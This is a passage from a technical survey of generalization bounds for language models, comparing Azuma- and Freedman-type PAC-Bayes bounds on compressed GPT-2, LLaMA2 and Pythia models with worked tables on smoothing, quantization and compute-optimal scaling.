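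| Losses | C | Hoeffding | Binary KL | Squared losses | Centred losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong, 3 percent errors | 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.0083 | 0.0084 | 0.0083 |
| | 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Log-loss, in nats | 0.001 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.045 |
| | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| | 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.05 |

For the classifier, measuring the variance does not improve on the binary KL bound, and at C = 0.1 it gives a slightly looser one. For the log-losses, the binary KL bound improves on Hoeffding's by 9 to 23 percent, while the centred bound is tighter than Hoeffding's by a factor of 2.6 to 6.

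Betting explains why the binary KL bound is so hard to beat on right-or-wrong losses. In a simple bet, each loss X multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ(p − X). If every X is 0 or 1, the λ that is best in hindsight gives a final wealth of exactly exp(m × kl(p̂‖p)). The penalties based on squares are simplified lower limits on this kind of wealth, so they cannot give a tighter bound from the same data. Kyoungseok Jang and colleagues proved a PAC-Bayes bound in 2023 that uses the best wealth in hindsight directly. Chugg and colleagues derive it from their recipe, and choosing λ in hindsight adds about 8 nats for a million data points. Up to constants, the bound implies both Maurer's bound and an empirical Bernstein bound by Ilya Tolstikhin and Yevgeny Seldin, so with independent data there is no need to choose between a KL bound and a Bernstein bound in advance.

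The experiments of Mhammedi and colleagues agree with the calculation, although they use logistic regression and not neural networks. They trained classifiers on eight standard datasets, drew weights from a normal distribution around the trained ones, and computed bounds on the error rate with δ = 0.05. Tolstikhin and Seldin's bound, which measures the variance of the losses, was worse than Maurer's on every dataset. Their own bound, which measures the variance of a difference, beat Maurer's on six of the eight. Five of the datasets show the pattern:

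| Dataset | Training examples | Test error | Maurer's bound | Bound of Mhammedi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haberman | 244 | 0.272 | 0.411 | 0.521 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 766 | 0.046 | 0.216 | 0.191 |
| Spambase | 3,680 | 0.173 | 0.312 | 0.293 |
| Mushroom | 6,500 | 0.002 | 0.055 | 0.018 |
| Adult | 24,130 | 0.168 | 0.234 | 0.195 |

Unlike a single zero-one loss, the difference of two can be −1, 0 or 1, so its mean does not determine its variance, and measuring the variance is worthwhile again. This should matter a lot on Adult, where about one prediction in six is wrong.

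But the bounds in this table also use different priors. Maurer's bound uses a prior fixed without data, while the new bound uses priors learned from each half of the data. On Mushroom the classifier makes almost no errors, so there is little variance to remove, and most of the improvement from 0.055 to 0.018 probably comes from the priors. Mhammedi and colleagues report that such priors substantially improve the other bounds too. They describe the experiments as a basic sanity check and leave deep networks to later work.

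## Token-level bounds from Azuma's inequality

The variance-based bound of 2025 builds on two papers led by Sanae Lotfi. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, first circulated in December 2023, treats each document as a data point, while *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points*, presented at NeurIPS 2024, treats each token as one. Both bound the gap by Δ√(C/2), where C is roughly the code length divided by the number of data points, so they differ mainly in whether they divide by the number of documents or tokens.

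### Eight million documents

Both papers use OpenWebText, a public recreation of the web corpus used to train GPT-2. Hugging Face's *openwebtext* page lists 8,013,769 documents and 9,040,017,095 tokens, or about 1,130 tokens per document. GPT-2 small has 124 million weights, or about 15 per document.

With this ratio, ordinary compression cannot give a non-vacuous bound at the document level. Suppose the loss has a range of 13 nats and the network's loss on the training text is 3 nats. Uniform guessing has a loss of 10.8 nats, so the bound is non-vacuous only if the gap term is below 7.8. C must then be below 0.72, which limits the description to about 8 million bits, or one bit for every 15 weights. Even one bit per weight would give a gap term of 30 nats.

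The 2023 paper therefore changed the training method to SubLoRA, which combines two ways of reducing the number of trainable values. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a large weight matrix at its random starting values and adds the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,024 × 1,024 weight matrix and a product of rank 16, the thin matrices have 32,768 trainable entries in total, instead of about a million. Subspace training makes every entry of the thin matrices a fixed random combination of a much shorter list of numbers, w, and adjusts only w.

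Describing the finished network requires the random seed, which regenerates the starting weights and the random combinations, plus a rounded and compressed copy of w. Stored in full, the matrix of combinations would have 25 billion elements if it generated a million entries from 25,000 numbers. SubLoRA builds it from two smaller matrices of about 160,000 elements each.

The tradeoff is a much worse network. Its document-level bound is 12.1 bits per token (the 8.4 nats mentioned earlier), compared with 15.6 bits for uniform guessing. A sample of its output begins "th he the startedt at its". A guarantee for such a network does little to explain why useful language models generalize.

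### Why token losses form a martingale

Counting tokens instead of documents divides C by about 1,130 and the gap term by about 34, but the tokens in a document depend on one another. Lotfi and colleagues used a martingale to handle this dependence. They also considered keeping the samples independent by listing all pairs of a context and its next token, training on a random subset of the pairs, and bounding the average loss on the full list. That approach is valid, but it changes how training works and covers only pairs that somebody has already collected.

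Take a network h fixed before anyone draws the text. Once the tokens x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁ are known, so is the probability that h gives to every possible next token, and therefore the loss it would incur on each. Only the identity of the next token is still random. Let Xᵢ be the loss on token i, and let μᵢ be its mean given the context:

μᵢ = the sum, over every token v in the vocabulary, of p(v | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) × (−log p_h(v | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)).

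Here p is the true probability under the source and p_h is the network's probability. As in the two-token example, the differences μᵢ − Xᵢ are martingale differences, and the tokenwise risk is the average of the conditional means,

tokenwise risk of h = (μ₁ + … + μₘ)/m.

The steps also need a limited range. If the loss lies between a and a + Δ, then μᵢ − Xᵢ lies between μᵢ − a − Δ and μᵢ − a. Both ends of this interval move with the context, but its length is always Δ. Azuma's inequality holds under this weaker condition, although textbooks often state it with fixed ends. *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds* (2026) includes a proof of this version because its authors knew of no reference that states it in exactly the form they needed. With the union bound over networks, the result for text is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network h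 satisfies

tokenwise risk ≤ empirical risk + Δ √( (L(h) + log 1/δ) / (2m) ).

For a large network, the last term is essentially Δ√(L(h)/(2m)).

Lotfi and colleagues define the source of the text as a sequence of independently drawn documents, joined by a special token that marks the end of each one. They also block the network from using anything before the most recent marker, so that its context matches the part of the text that influences the next token. The martingale argument would work without this block.

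### What a low tokenwise risk rules out

Although the tokenwise risk keeps the training contexts, a network can't make it low by memorizing the training text if the next token is uncertain. In the two-token example, suppose the training text is "light rain" and the network gives "rain" a probability of 0.99 after "light". Its loss on the second token is 0.01 nats. But the source produces "snow" half the time, so the expected loss on a redrawn token is 2.3 nats, more than three times the 0.69 nats of a network that gives both words a probability of one half.

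These probabilities can almost never be learned from real text by counting. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) examined batches of up to a few million tokens from FineWeb, a web corpus, and found that nearly all contexts occur only once.

Lotfi and colleagues estimated how uncertain the next token is, using LLaMA2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, as a stand-in for the true source. For fixed contexts from a training corpus, they computed the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, which is the average loss of a perfect predictor. This entropy was high for many tokens, and on average as high at position 768 of a document as at position 128. A low tokenwise risk therefore requires generalizing to continuations that the training text doesn't contain, though not to new contexts.

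They also report that their bounds predict performance on other tasks, correlating 98.9 percent with perplexity (a measure of average loss) and 99.4 percent with error. This evidence is weak because it comes from three sizes of GPT-2, whose bounds in this experiment are all around 11 bits, and almost any quantity that improves with size would correlate well across three points. For ordinary GPT-2 models after quantization, the bounds get worse with size while performance on the same tasks improves.

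### Giving the loss a maximum

Prediction smoothing, which gives the loss the finite range that Azuma's inequality needs, replaces the network's probability p_h with

(1 − α) p_h + α/V,

where V is the vocabulary size and α is a weight between 0 and 1. No token now has a probability below α/V, so the loss is never more than log(V/α). The smallest possible loss is slightly above zero, because no token can have a probability above 1 − α + α/V. The difference between these two extremes is the range,

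Δ = log(1 + (1 − α)V/α).

A larger α reduces the range but makes good predictions less confident. Smoothing raises the loss on a token by at most log(1/(1 − α)), and it lowers the loss on tokens to which the network assigned very low probability. The table shows the trade-off for GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The gap term assumes that GPT-2 small is stored in 4 bits per weight, which gives C = 0.038 on OpenWebText.

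| Weight α | Range Δ (nats) | Most that smoothing can add to a loss | Gap term Δ√(C/2) | Sum of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 17.7 | 0.001 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| 0.01 | 15.4 | 0.01 | 2.13 | 2.14 |
| 0.1 | 13.0 | 0.11 | 1.80 | 1.90 |
| 0.5 | 10.8 | 0.69 | 1.49 | 2.19 |

The 2023 paper chose one α for the whole text by trying a grid of values. The token-level paper lets α vary with the context by adding a small output layer that computes α for each token. It trains this layer afterwards to minimize the bound, which improves the bound noticeably over the best single α.

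If each token has its own αᵢ, the ranges Δᵢ also differ, and Δ in the bound becomes their root mean square. *PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Martingales and Multiarmed Bandits* (2011) notes that this form of Azuma's inequality has the advantage that a single step with a wide range matters less as the number of steps grows.

However, the proof in the token-level paper treats the Δᵢ as constants, and they are random if they depend on the context. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) explains that Azuma's inequality also allows ranges that are predictable from the past, but only if the sum of their squares has a ceiling fixed in advance. Without a ceiling, the theorem can fail. Suppose a document is a long series of fair coin flips, and a network gives heads a probability of 0.8 until heads are so far ahead that its average loss is further below its expected value than the bound allows. The network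 then sets α to 1 for the rest of the document. The range is zero from that point on, so the sum of squares stops growing and the bound is still violated at the end. In a long enough document, the bound fails this way with probability close to 1.

Fixing a grid of values of λ in advance, as with Freedman's inequality, makes the bound valid for predictable ranges. This adds only a few nats to a code length of millions or billions, so the numbers in the experiments would barely change.

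### Less compression during training

Lotfi and colleagues first trained GPT-2 small from scratch on OpenWebText with weights compressed by LoRA, SubLoRA, Kronecker products or Monarch matrices. A Kronecker product builds a large matrix by multiplying every entry of one small matrix by every entry of another. A Monarch matrix is the product of two matrices that are zero outside small blocks along the diagonal, with a reordering in between. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, two square Kronecker factors have 2,048 entries in total, and two Monarch factors have 65,536 entries inside their blocks.

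They also applied only post-training quantization, which rounds the finished weights to a small set of values, to the public GPT-2 models, which were trained in the ordinary way. The table gives their bounds in bits per token and their bounds on top-1 error, the share of tokens for which the network's top prediction is wrong.

| Network | Method | Bound (bits per token) | Bound on top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
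| GPT-2 small, 124M weights | SubLoRA | 10.49 | 90.4% |
| | Kronecker with subspace training | 10.02 | 88.8% |
| | Kronecker | 8.03 | 80.8% |
| | LoRA, extended to more layers | 7.85 | 78.2% |
| | Monarch | 7.65 | 75.9% |
| | Post-training quantization only | 7.61 | 74.8% |
| GPT-2 medium, 355M weights | Post-training quantization only | 8.50 | 79.2% |
| GPT-2 large, 774M weights | Post-training quantization only | 10.47 | 89.5% |
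| Uniform guessing | | 15.62 | 99.99% |

Subspace training, which was essential at the document level, is harmful at the token level. Suppose w has 50,000 numbers at 4 bits each and the range is 18.8 bits. The gap term is 1.7 bits with documents as data points but only 0.05 bits with tokens, so nearly all of the token-level bound comes from the network's poor loss. A longer description would increase the gap term only slightly and allow a much better fit.

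The best result needs no special training. These were the first non-vacuous bounds for language models compressed only after training. The quantized GPT-2 small writes fluent English, and its sample is a plausible news story about a brain study. *Requential Coding* (2026) still uses OpenWebText to compare ways of describing a network, but with the variance-based bound from 2025.

A bound of 7.61 bits is hard to interpret alone, so Lotfi and colleagues compared it with bounds for Markov chains, which predict the next token from counts of what followed the last k tokens. They also trained versions of GPT-2 that could see only k tokens.

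| Tokens of context | Quantized GPT-2 small | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 11.1 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 15.3 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 22.4 |
| 1,024 | 7.6 | – |

The Markov chain is better with at most one token of context because it is so simple to describe. With four tokens, its bound of 22.4 bits is vacuous, since the chains use α = 0.1, which caps the loss at 18.9 bits. Lotfi and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing number of counts to store. The chains were also fitted to only a million tokens, which probably did not include most of the four-token contexts in the full corpus. GPT-2's bound is about three bits lower than that of any of these chains, so it certifies more than knowledge of common word pairs.

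### Networks with up to 70 billion weights

The largest experiments use Meta's LLaMA models, which other researchers had already quantized with QuIP#, a method that rounds the weights so as to preserve each layer's outputs. Lotfi and colleagues compressed the files with gzip, counted the bits, and evaluated the models on Amber, a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens. They give the following bounds for LLaMA2 in bits per token, compared with 14.97 for uniform guessing.

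| Model | 2 bits per weight | 3 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 4.35 | 4.49 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.52 | 4.76 | 4.96 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.14 | 6.77 | 7.33 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 4.54 | 4.65 | 4.83 |

The main text prints 6.39 for the 70B model at 2 bits, but the error rates beside it belong to the Chat version, so this report uses the value in the appendix. For the 7B model at 2 bits, the bound on the top-1 error is 47.5 percent. So, with at least 95 percent probability, the model's first guess is right on more than half of the redrawn tokens.

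The bound is valid even though Meta has not disclosed the training data, because the code length accounts for any training on Amber. If the model did not train on Amber, the bound is much looser than necessary, since a plain test-set bound would apply.

By a rough calculation, the Azuma term contributes about 1.15 of the 4.28 bits. Seven billion weights at 2 bits each take up 14 billion bits, or 0.008 nats per token of Amber, and the range is 18.1 bits with α = 0.1. Smoothing adds at most 0.15 bits. Another 0.2 bits come from estimating the loss on a sample. Evaluating it on all 1.2 trillion tokens would take too much compute, so Lotfi and colleagues used 10,000 random ones and accounted for the uncertainty with a second Hoeffding-type bound. The remaining 2.8 bits or so are the model's loss on the text.

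The 70B model has ten times as many weights, so its Azuma term is √10 times as large, about 3.6 bits. Its better fit to the text offsets only a few tenths of a bit of this. The bounds also get worse with more bits per weight, for the same reason. They are consistently lowest for the smallest model, although the larger ones predict text better. The Chat versions have the same number of weights as the base models, so their higher bounds come almost entirely from a higher loss on web text after fine-tuning for dialogue, and do not show that they are worse at dialogue.

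The method also works outside natural language. Lotfi and colleagues trained three networks on families of related human antibody sequences, whose tokens are mostly amino acids. The bounds are 1.62 bits per token for 94 million weights, 2.06 for 212 million and 2.41 for 377 million, while uniform guessing gives 4.86. The bounds hold the contexts fixed, which suits this use because biologists often start from a known antibody and ask which changes to try.

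### The worst token at every position

Azuma's inequality uses half the range of the loss where Freedman's uses its standard deviation. For GPT-2's vocabulary with α = 0.1, half the range is 6.5 nats.

The losses would vary that much only if the network gave the correct token its smallest possible probability, two in a million, at half of all positions and a probability close to one at the other half.

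Real losses are uneven across tokens. *Rho-1* (2024) tracked the loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens while a language model trained. The loss stayed low throughout for 51 percent of them and stayed high for only 11 percent, probably because the latter are inherently hard to predict. Mathematical reasoning text is even more predictable. In two collections of such text, *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that only one token in 200 has an entropy above about 1.6, whereas uniform guessing would give more than 10. Web pages are less predictable. *Lost in Backpropagation* ran a LLaMA model on FineWeb and found an entropy above 5 in a noticeable share of contexts. The Azuma term treats all these positions alike, however predictable the next token is.

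## A Freedman-type bound for compute-optimal language models

The Azuma bounds for LLaMA2 got worse as the models grew, mostly because all three sizes used the same 1.2 trillion tokens. Developers normally train larger models on more text. Finzi and colleagues compare models whose training text grows in proportion to their size, and they replace Azuma's inequality with their measured-variance inequality. The resulting bound on the generalization gap has four terms. The variance appears in only one, which is a small part of the total for the models they tested.

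### Twenty tokens per parameter

The computation needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted the results of more than 400 models with the formula

loss = E + A/Nᵘ + B/Dʷ.

E is the loss that no model can remove. The other two terms are the extra loss from having finitely many parameters and from having finitely many tokens. People call the formula the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model that DeepMind trained according to it.

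Suppose the budget N × D is fixed. Raising N by 1 percent then means cutting D by 1 percent, which lowers the parameter term by u percent of its value and raises the token term by w percent of its value. At the best split these changes cancel, so

u × A/Nᵘ = w × B/Dʷ.

If the two exponents are equal, this gives D/N = (B/A)^(1/u) for a compute-optimal model, whatever the budget. A developer with four times the computation should then double both the parameters and the tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the fitted exponents are nearly equal. With an exponent of 0.35, the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter requires B to be about 2.85 times A. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this ratio as a calibration against real training runs, because the fitted coefficients do not produce it cleanly. Chinchilla itself has this ratio,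 with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens.

Storing each parameter in b bits gives a description of bN log 2 nats. Every description has the same length, so the code needs no extra bits to mark where a file ends. Dividing by the number of tokens gives

C = b log 2 × N/D + log(K/δ)/D,

where K is the number of values of λ on the grid. With 4 bits and 20 tokens per parameter, the first part is 0.139. With K = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the second part is 11.5 nats spread over billions of tokens, which we can ignore. C is therefore the same for a compute-optimal model with 100 million parameters as for one with 100 billion.

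### Assembling the bound

Let Xᵢ be the loss on token i and Yᵢ its predictable centre, again the network's own expected loss at that position. Because λ must stay below 1/Δ, the measured-variance inequality never gives a limit below ΔC. Finzi and colleagues split that part off and write

gap ≤ ΔC + Σ√C,

where the loss variation Σ collects everything else.

They apply this to a network made by quantizing the trained network h and then smoothing its predictions with weight α. Smoothing caps the loss at log(V/α) for a vocabulary of V tokens, and the centre is never negative, so Δ = log(V/α) is a valid range.

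A larger α shrinks the range term, C log(V/α), but it also makes the predictions worse, raising the loss on any token by up to −log(1 − α + α/V). Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives α = C/(1 + C), apart from a factor V/(V − 1) that is almost exactly 1. At C = 0.139 this is 0.12. The sum of the two costs is then at most

C log V + (1 + C) log(1 + C) − C log C.

Finzi and colleagues round the last two terms up to √(2C). The best α depends only on C, which a researcher knows before seeing any data, so choosing α adds nothing to the code length.

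The last step compares the quantized network with the original one. The quantization gap is the empirical risk of the quantized network minus that of h. With probability at least 1 − δ,

tokenwise risk of the smoothed, quantized network ≤ empirical risk of h + C log V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantization gap.

Σ is best computed from the paper's appendix, because the main text has a few slips. The main text's theorem for networks measures variation as the loss minus the centre, but the proof requires the centre minus the loss, divided by Δ. The sign matters because the penalty q(a) = a − log(1 + a) is not symmetric. If a loss exceeds its centre by half the range, the penalty should be q(−0.5) = 0.19, but with the sign reversed it is only 0.09. The theorem also takes the centre's probabilities from the original network h. They must come from the quantized network, because the union bound gives each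 quantized network its own share of δ and the description doesn't include the exact weights of h.

### What Σ measures

To get the formula for Σ, start from the inequality with a fixed λ,

gap ≤ (1/λ) × (average of q(λ(Yᵢ − Xᵢ))) + C/λ,

and write θ for λΔ, which lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting ΔC and dividing by √C leaves

Σ = (Δ/(θ√C)) × (average of q(θ(Yᵢ − Xᵢ)/Δ)) + Δ√C (1 − θ)/θ.

We take the smallest value over the grid of θ.

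The formula is awkward to read, but it has a simple upper limit. Since log(1 + a) ≥ a/(1 + a), the penalty q(a) is at most a²/(1 + a). No loss exceeds its centre by more than Δ, so a is never below −λΔ. With s² for the average of (Xᵢ − Yᵢ)², the limit on the gap becomes

λs²/(1 − λΔ) + C/λ = ΔC + s²/(1/λ − Δ) + C(1/λ − Δ).

The product of the last two terms is s²C for every λ, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This happens at 1/λ = Δ + s/√C, where their sum is 2s√C. Hence Σ ≤ 2s, which is twice the root-mean-square distance of the losses from their centres.

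Finzi and colleagues report that the exact formula gives values about five times smaller than this limit. Part of the reason is that a²/(1 + a) is about twice q(a) for small a. The rest comes from the fact that Σ depends on C as well as on the losses. For small C, the best λ is about √(2C)/s, as before. If C is larger than about s²/(2Δ²), that value lies above 1/Δ, where the proof does not allow it. The best allowed θ is then close to 1, and

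Σ√C ≈ s²/(2Δ).

In this regime the variation adds a fixed amount to the bound, whatever C is.

The earlier invented example shows the effect. Half the losses are one nat above their centres, half are one nat below, and Δ is 10, so the limit 2s is 2 nats in every row.

| C | Exact Σ | Σ√C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.050 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 0.001 | 1.10 | 0.035 |
| 0.0001 | 1.31 | 0.013 |

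As C goes to zero, Σ approaches √2 × s, or 1.41 here. Σ changes by a factor of eight across the four rows even though the losses are the same. Measuring Σ at one value of C therefore gives little information about Σ at another.

Even a perfect language model's loss would vary. If the model's probabilities match those of the source, each centre is the true conditional mean, and s² is the average varentropy, the variance of a perfect predictor's loss. Entropy is the mean of that loss, and it can differ a lot from varentropy. In the two-token example, a perfect network's loss after "light" is 0.69 nats whichever word follows, so the varentropy is zero even though the next word is as uncertain as it can be. After "heavy", the loss is 0.11 nats for "rain" and 2.30 for "snow", so the entropy is only 0.33 nats but the varentropy is 0.43. Σ stays above zero because in some text the next token is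 usually obvious but occasionally surprising.

### The Pythia experiments

Pythia is a family of public language models with checkpoints saved throughout training, so researchers can choose the checkpoint at which each model had seen about 20 tokens per parameter. The models were trained on the Pile, a large public text corpus. Finzi and colleagues quantized the checkpoints to 4 bits with GPTQ, which rounds each weight matrix column by column and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for the error. They set δ = 0.01 and used 1,000 evenly spaced values of θ.

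The two smallest models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, reach the compute-optimal point very early, where saved checkpoints are sparse, so the paper interpolates their measurements to the compute-optimal ratio. It leaves out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because that model did not quantize properly.

The measured loss variation falls with size and follows the curve

Σ ≈ 0.27 + 8337 × N^(−0.54).

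The table uses this curve, with C = 0.139 and log V = 10.8. The sum leaves out the quantization gap, estimated at around 0.1 nats in a typical case.

| Parameters | Σ | Σ√C | C log V | √(2C) | Sum (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.58 | 0.22 | 1.50 | 0.53 | 2.24 |
| 1 billion | 0.39 | 0.14 | 1.50 | 0.53 | 2.17 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.31 | 0.12 | 1.50 | 0.53 | 2.14 |
| Limit of the curve | 0.27 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.53 | 2.13 |

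With an empirical risk of 2 nats, the 6.9-billion-parameter model has a bound of about 4.2 nats per token. The plotted bounds for the whole family are roughly 6 nats or lower. None of them is vacuous, since uniform guessing has a loss of 10.8 nats.

According to the paper's title, compute-optimal models provably generalize better with scale, and the bounds do fall as the models grow. Most of the decrease comes from lower empirical risk, which would lower any bound of the form "empirical risk plus something", and very little comes from the gap. Between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, Σ√C drops by a tenth of a nat and the quantization gap by a fraction of a nat, while the two large terms depend only on C and do not change.

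The curve for Σ is also too uncertain to justify four digits. Its three constants were fitted to data from only a handful of models, two of which have interpolated values. The floor of 0.27 is an extrapolation, since the largest model is still about 15 percent above it. In a worked example, Finzi and colleagues take Σ to be about 0.1, which is below the curve's floor. The error hardly affects their total of 1.8 nats (for 3 bits per parameter), because the Σ term is so small.

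As in the LLaMA2 experiments, the empirical risk is itself an estimate. Finzi and colleagues measured it and Σ on 10,000 random tokens with their contexts and covered the error with Hoeffding's inequality. They drew this sample after training, so the inequality applies to a fixed network and needs no code length. The smoothed loss has a range of about 12.9 nats. At δ = 0.01, the error in the empirical risk alone could be as large as

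12.9 × √(4.6/20,000) ≈ 0.2 nats,

which is more than Σ√C for every model above about 200 million parameters. So for most of the family, the sampling error loosens the bound more than the loss variation does. The remedy is cheap. A hundred thousand tokens would bring the error down to 0.06 nats. With the same 10,000 tokens, a Bernstein-type inequality would roughly halve it if the loss has a standard deviation of 3 nats.

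### The gain over Azuma

The range Δ contributes a term Δ√(C/2) to Azuma's bound and ΔC to the new bound. With Δ = log V, these terms are 2.85 and 1.50 nats for a compute-optimal model with C = 0.139. Azuma's term is 1/√(2C) times the new one. This ratio is 1.9 at C = 0.139, grows as C shrinks, and reaches 1 at C = 1/2.

Azuma's inequality also needs smoothing. The same minimization over α works with C replaced by c = √(C/2), so the smoothed Azuma bound has the terms c log V + (1 + c) log(1 + c) − c log c. The table compares the complete bounds, with the unrounded smoothing term in both and without the quantization gap. It sets the loss variation s² to 3, the value implied by Σ√C ≈ s²/(2Δ) for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. All rows assume 4 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

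| Tokens per parameter | C | C log V | Azuma: log V × √(C/2) | Complete limit, new bound | Complete limit, Azuma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,900 | 0.0015 | 0.016 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 73 | 0.038 | 0.41 | 1.49 | 0.68 | 1.91 |
| 20 | 0.139 | 1.50 | 2.85 | 2.04 | 3.50 |
| 5.5 | 0.5 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 6.5 | 6.4 |

At C = 1/2, c equals C, so the two bounds differ only in the Σ√C term, which makes the new one slightly looser. A model quantized to 4 bits reaches this point at 5.5 tokens per parameter. With fewer tokens per parameter, Azuma's inequality gives the tighter bound.

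The row with 73 tokens per parameter is GPT-2 small on OpenWebText. The new inequality would lower its token-level bound of 7.6 bits by roughly 1.2 nats (1.8 bits), provided its losses vary about as much as Pythia's.

In the compute-optimal row, the limit is 2.04 nats, and C log V makes up three quarters of it. If every loss matched its centre, Σ would be zero and the limit would still be 1.92. The variance still matters indirectly, because the inequality replaces √(C/2) with C by adding a term that grows with the variation. If the losses were at each end of their range half the time, as Azuma's inequality assumes, Σ√C would be about 1.8 nats instead of 0.12, and the new bound would be slightly worse than Azuma's.

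*Agentic Large Language Models* gives the ratio in the row with 1,900 tokens per parameter, which is for LLaMA-3 8B. Developers often train a small model far past the compute-optimal point because a smaller model is cheaper to run once it has many users. C is then so small that λ stays below its maximum, and the limit is close to √(2s²C), which is Freedman's variance term. Almost the whole limit depends on the variance, and it is four times tighter than Azuma's. Although the bound was designed for compute-optimal models, it gains most from the variance on models that are far from compute-optimal.

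### The smoothing cost

Researchers can tighten the Pythia bounds by replacing the second-largest term, √(2C), with (1 + C) log(1 + C) − C log C, the smaller expression in the preceding line of the proof.

| C | Rounded: √(2C) | Unrounded | 0.27 × √C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.139 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.056 | 0.027 |
| 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.0079 | 0.0085 |
| 0.0001 | 0.014 | 0.0010 | 0.0027 |

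For the Pythia models, the rounded penalty is a tenth of a nat larger than the unrounded one, a difference about as large as the entire loss-variation term. As C falls, the difference shrinks but the ratio grows, reaching about 14 at C = 0.0001, because the unrounded penalty behaves like C log(1/C) while the rounded one shrinks only like √C.

This changes what the theorem implies if C can be made to shrink as models grow. Finzi and colleagues conclude that the gap would then close no faster than √C, because the smoothing cost would eventually dominate the other terms. They speculate that a more sophisticated treatment of unbounded losses could remove this cost and let the gap shrink in proportion to C. The unrounded cost already shrinks almost that fast, so no new treatment is needed. But the rate does not improve, because Σ√C is now the slowest term to shrink and Σ has a positive lower bound.

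When C is small, the floor is also higher than the fitted 0.27. That value was measured at C near 0.139, where Σ is far below its eventual value. The Pythia figures imply a root-mean-square variation s between 1 and 1.7 nats, depending on whether we start from the "five times smaller" remark or from s²/(2Δ). For very small C, Σ would then rise to √2 × s, between 1.4 and 2.4. At C = 0.0001, Σ√C would be between 0.014 and 0.024 nats, five to nine times what the fitted floor gives. By coincidence, this is about the size of the rounded smoothing term we just removed.

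Better inequalities will not remove this √C. For a single network fixed in advance, C is log(1/δ)/m, and the average of m losses fluctuates around its expected value by an amount proportional to √(variance/m).

### Fewer bits per parameter

At 20 tokens per parameter, each bit stored per parameter adds about 0.45 nats to the limit through C log V and the smoothing term. Storing the weights at lower precision therefore tightens the bound, as long as the rounding doesn't degrade the network too much.

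Neural networks work surprisingly well after their weights are rounded. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, rounded most of the weights of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, to 4 bits without any correction. Its loss on web text rose by 0.019 nats, and its average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by 0.43 percentage points. In the trained network, the new error that a layer adds tends to point against the error it inherits, so the two partly cancel. When Chen and colleagues artificially removed this cancellation in the middle layers, the final relative error nearly tripled. The usual explanation, that rounded weights are close to the original ones, is not enough to explain the small loss in performance. Random weights are just as close to their rounded versions, yet the rounding error in the final layer was 5.5 times larger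 in an untrained copy of the network.

Finzi and colleagues have a theoretical reason to expect that larger models quantize even better. Rounding moves the weights a little, and the loss then rises according to its curvature. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, describes that curvature, and each of its N eigenvalues is the curvature along one direction. Let T be the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues. Their argument follows QuIP, a quantization method that first applies a random rotation so that no single weight is much larger than the rest. For an acceptable loss increase Q, it gives

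bits per parameter ≤ log₂(T/√(NQ)) + a very slowly growing term.

If T grows more slowly than √N, the number of bits per parameter falls as the model grows. For example, if T grows like N^0.4, a model with ten times as many parameters would need a third of a bit less per parameter, which is worth 0.15 nats.

The evidence for that condition is thin. They estimated the eigenvalues for one Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, and found that most are close to zero. From this they infer that T grows less than proportionally to N, but the argument needs T to grow more slowly than √N, a much stronger condition. One model is also not enough to tell how T changes with size. Some of the eigenvalues were negative, and they fixed this by shifting the whole spectrum upward. The shift makes the many eigenvalues near zero positive, so T grows in proportion to N. They also acknowledge that the version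 of QuIP in the argument takes too much computation to run.

Measurements of the quantization gap point in different directions. In the Pythia experiments it falls with size, though not by much with GPTQ. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) used the same models and the same quantization method at many more checkpoints, and fitted

loss increase ≈ 0.017 × D^0.525 / (N^0.226 × b^5.50).

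Rounding the weights raises the loss less in larger models if the amount of training text is fixed, and more in models trained for longer. At 20 tokens per parameter, model size and training text grow together, and the formula makes the loss increase proportional to N^0.3, so it doubles with every tenfold increase in size. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, fitted models of up to 220 million parameters and found nearly equal exponents for D and N, which makes the loss increase roughly constant for compute-optimal models. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) covers networks trained with rounded weights, and in its 268 runs the error again fell with model size and rose with the number of tokens.

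The dispute affects the choice of b. The table uses the Pythia formula for a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens, with the unrounded smoothing penalty. Including the Σ√C term would add about 0.1 nats to every row.

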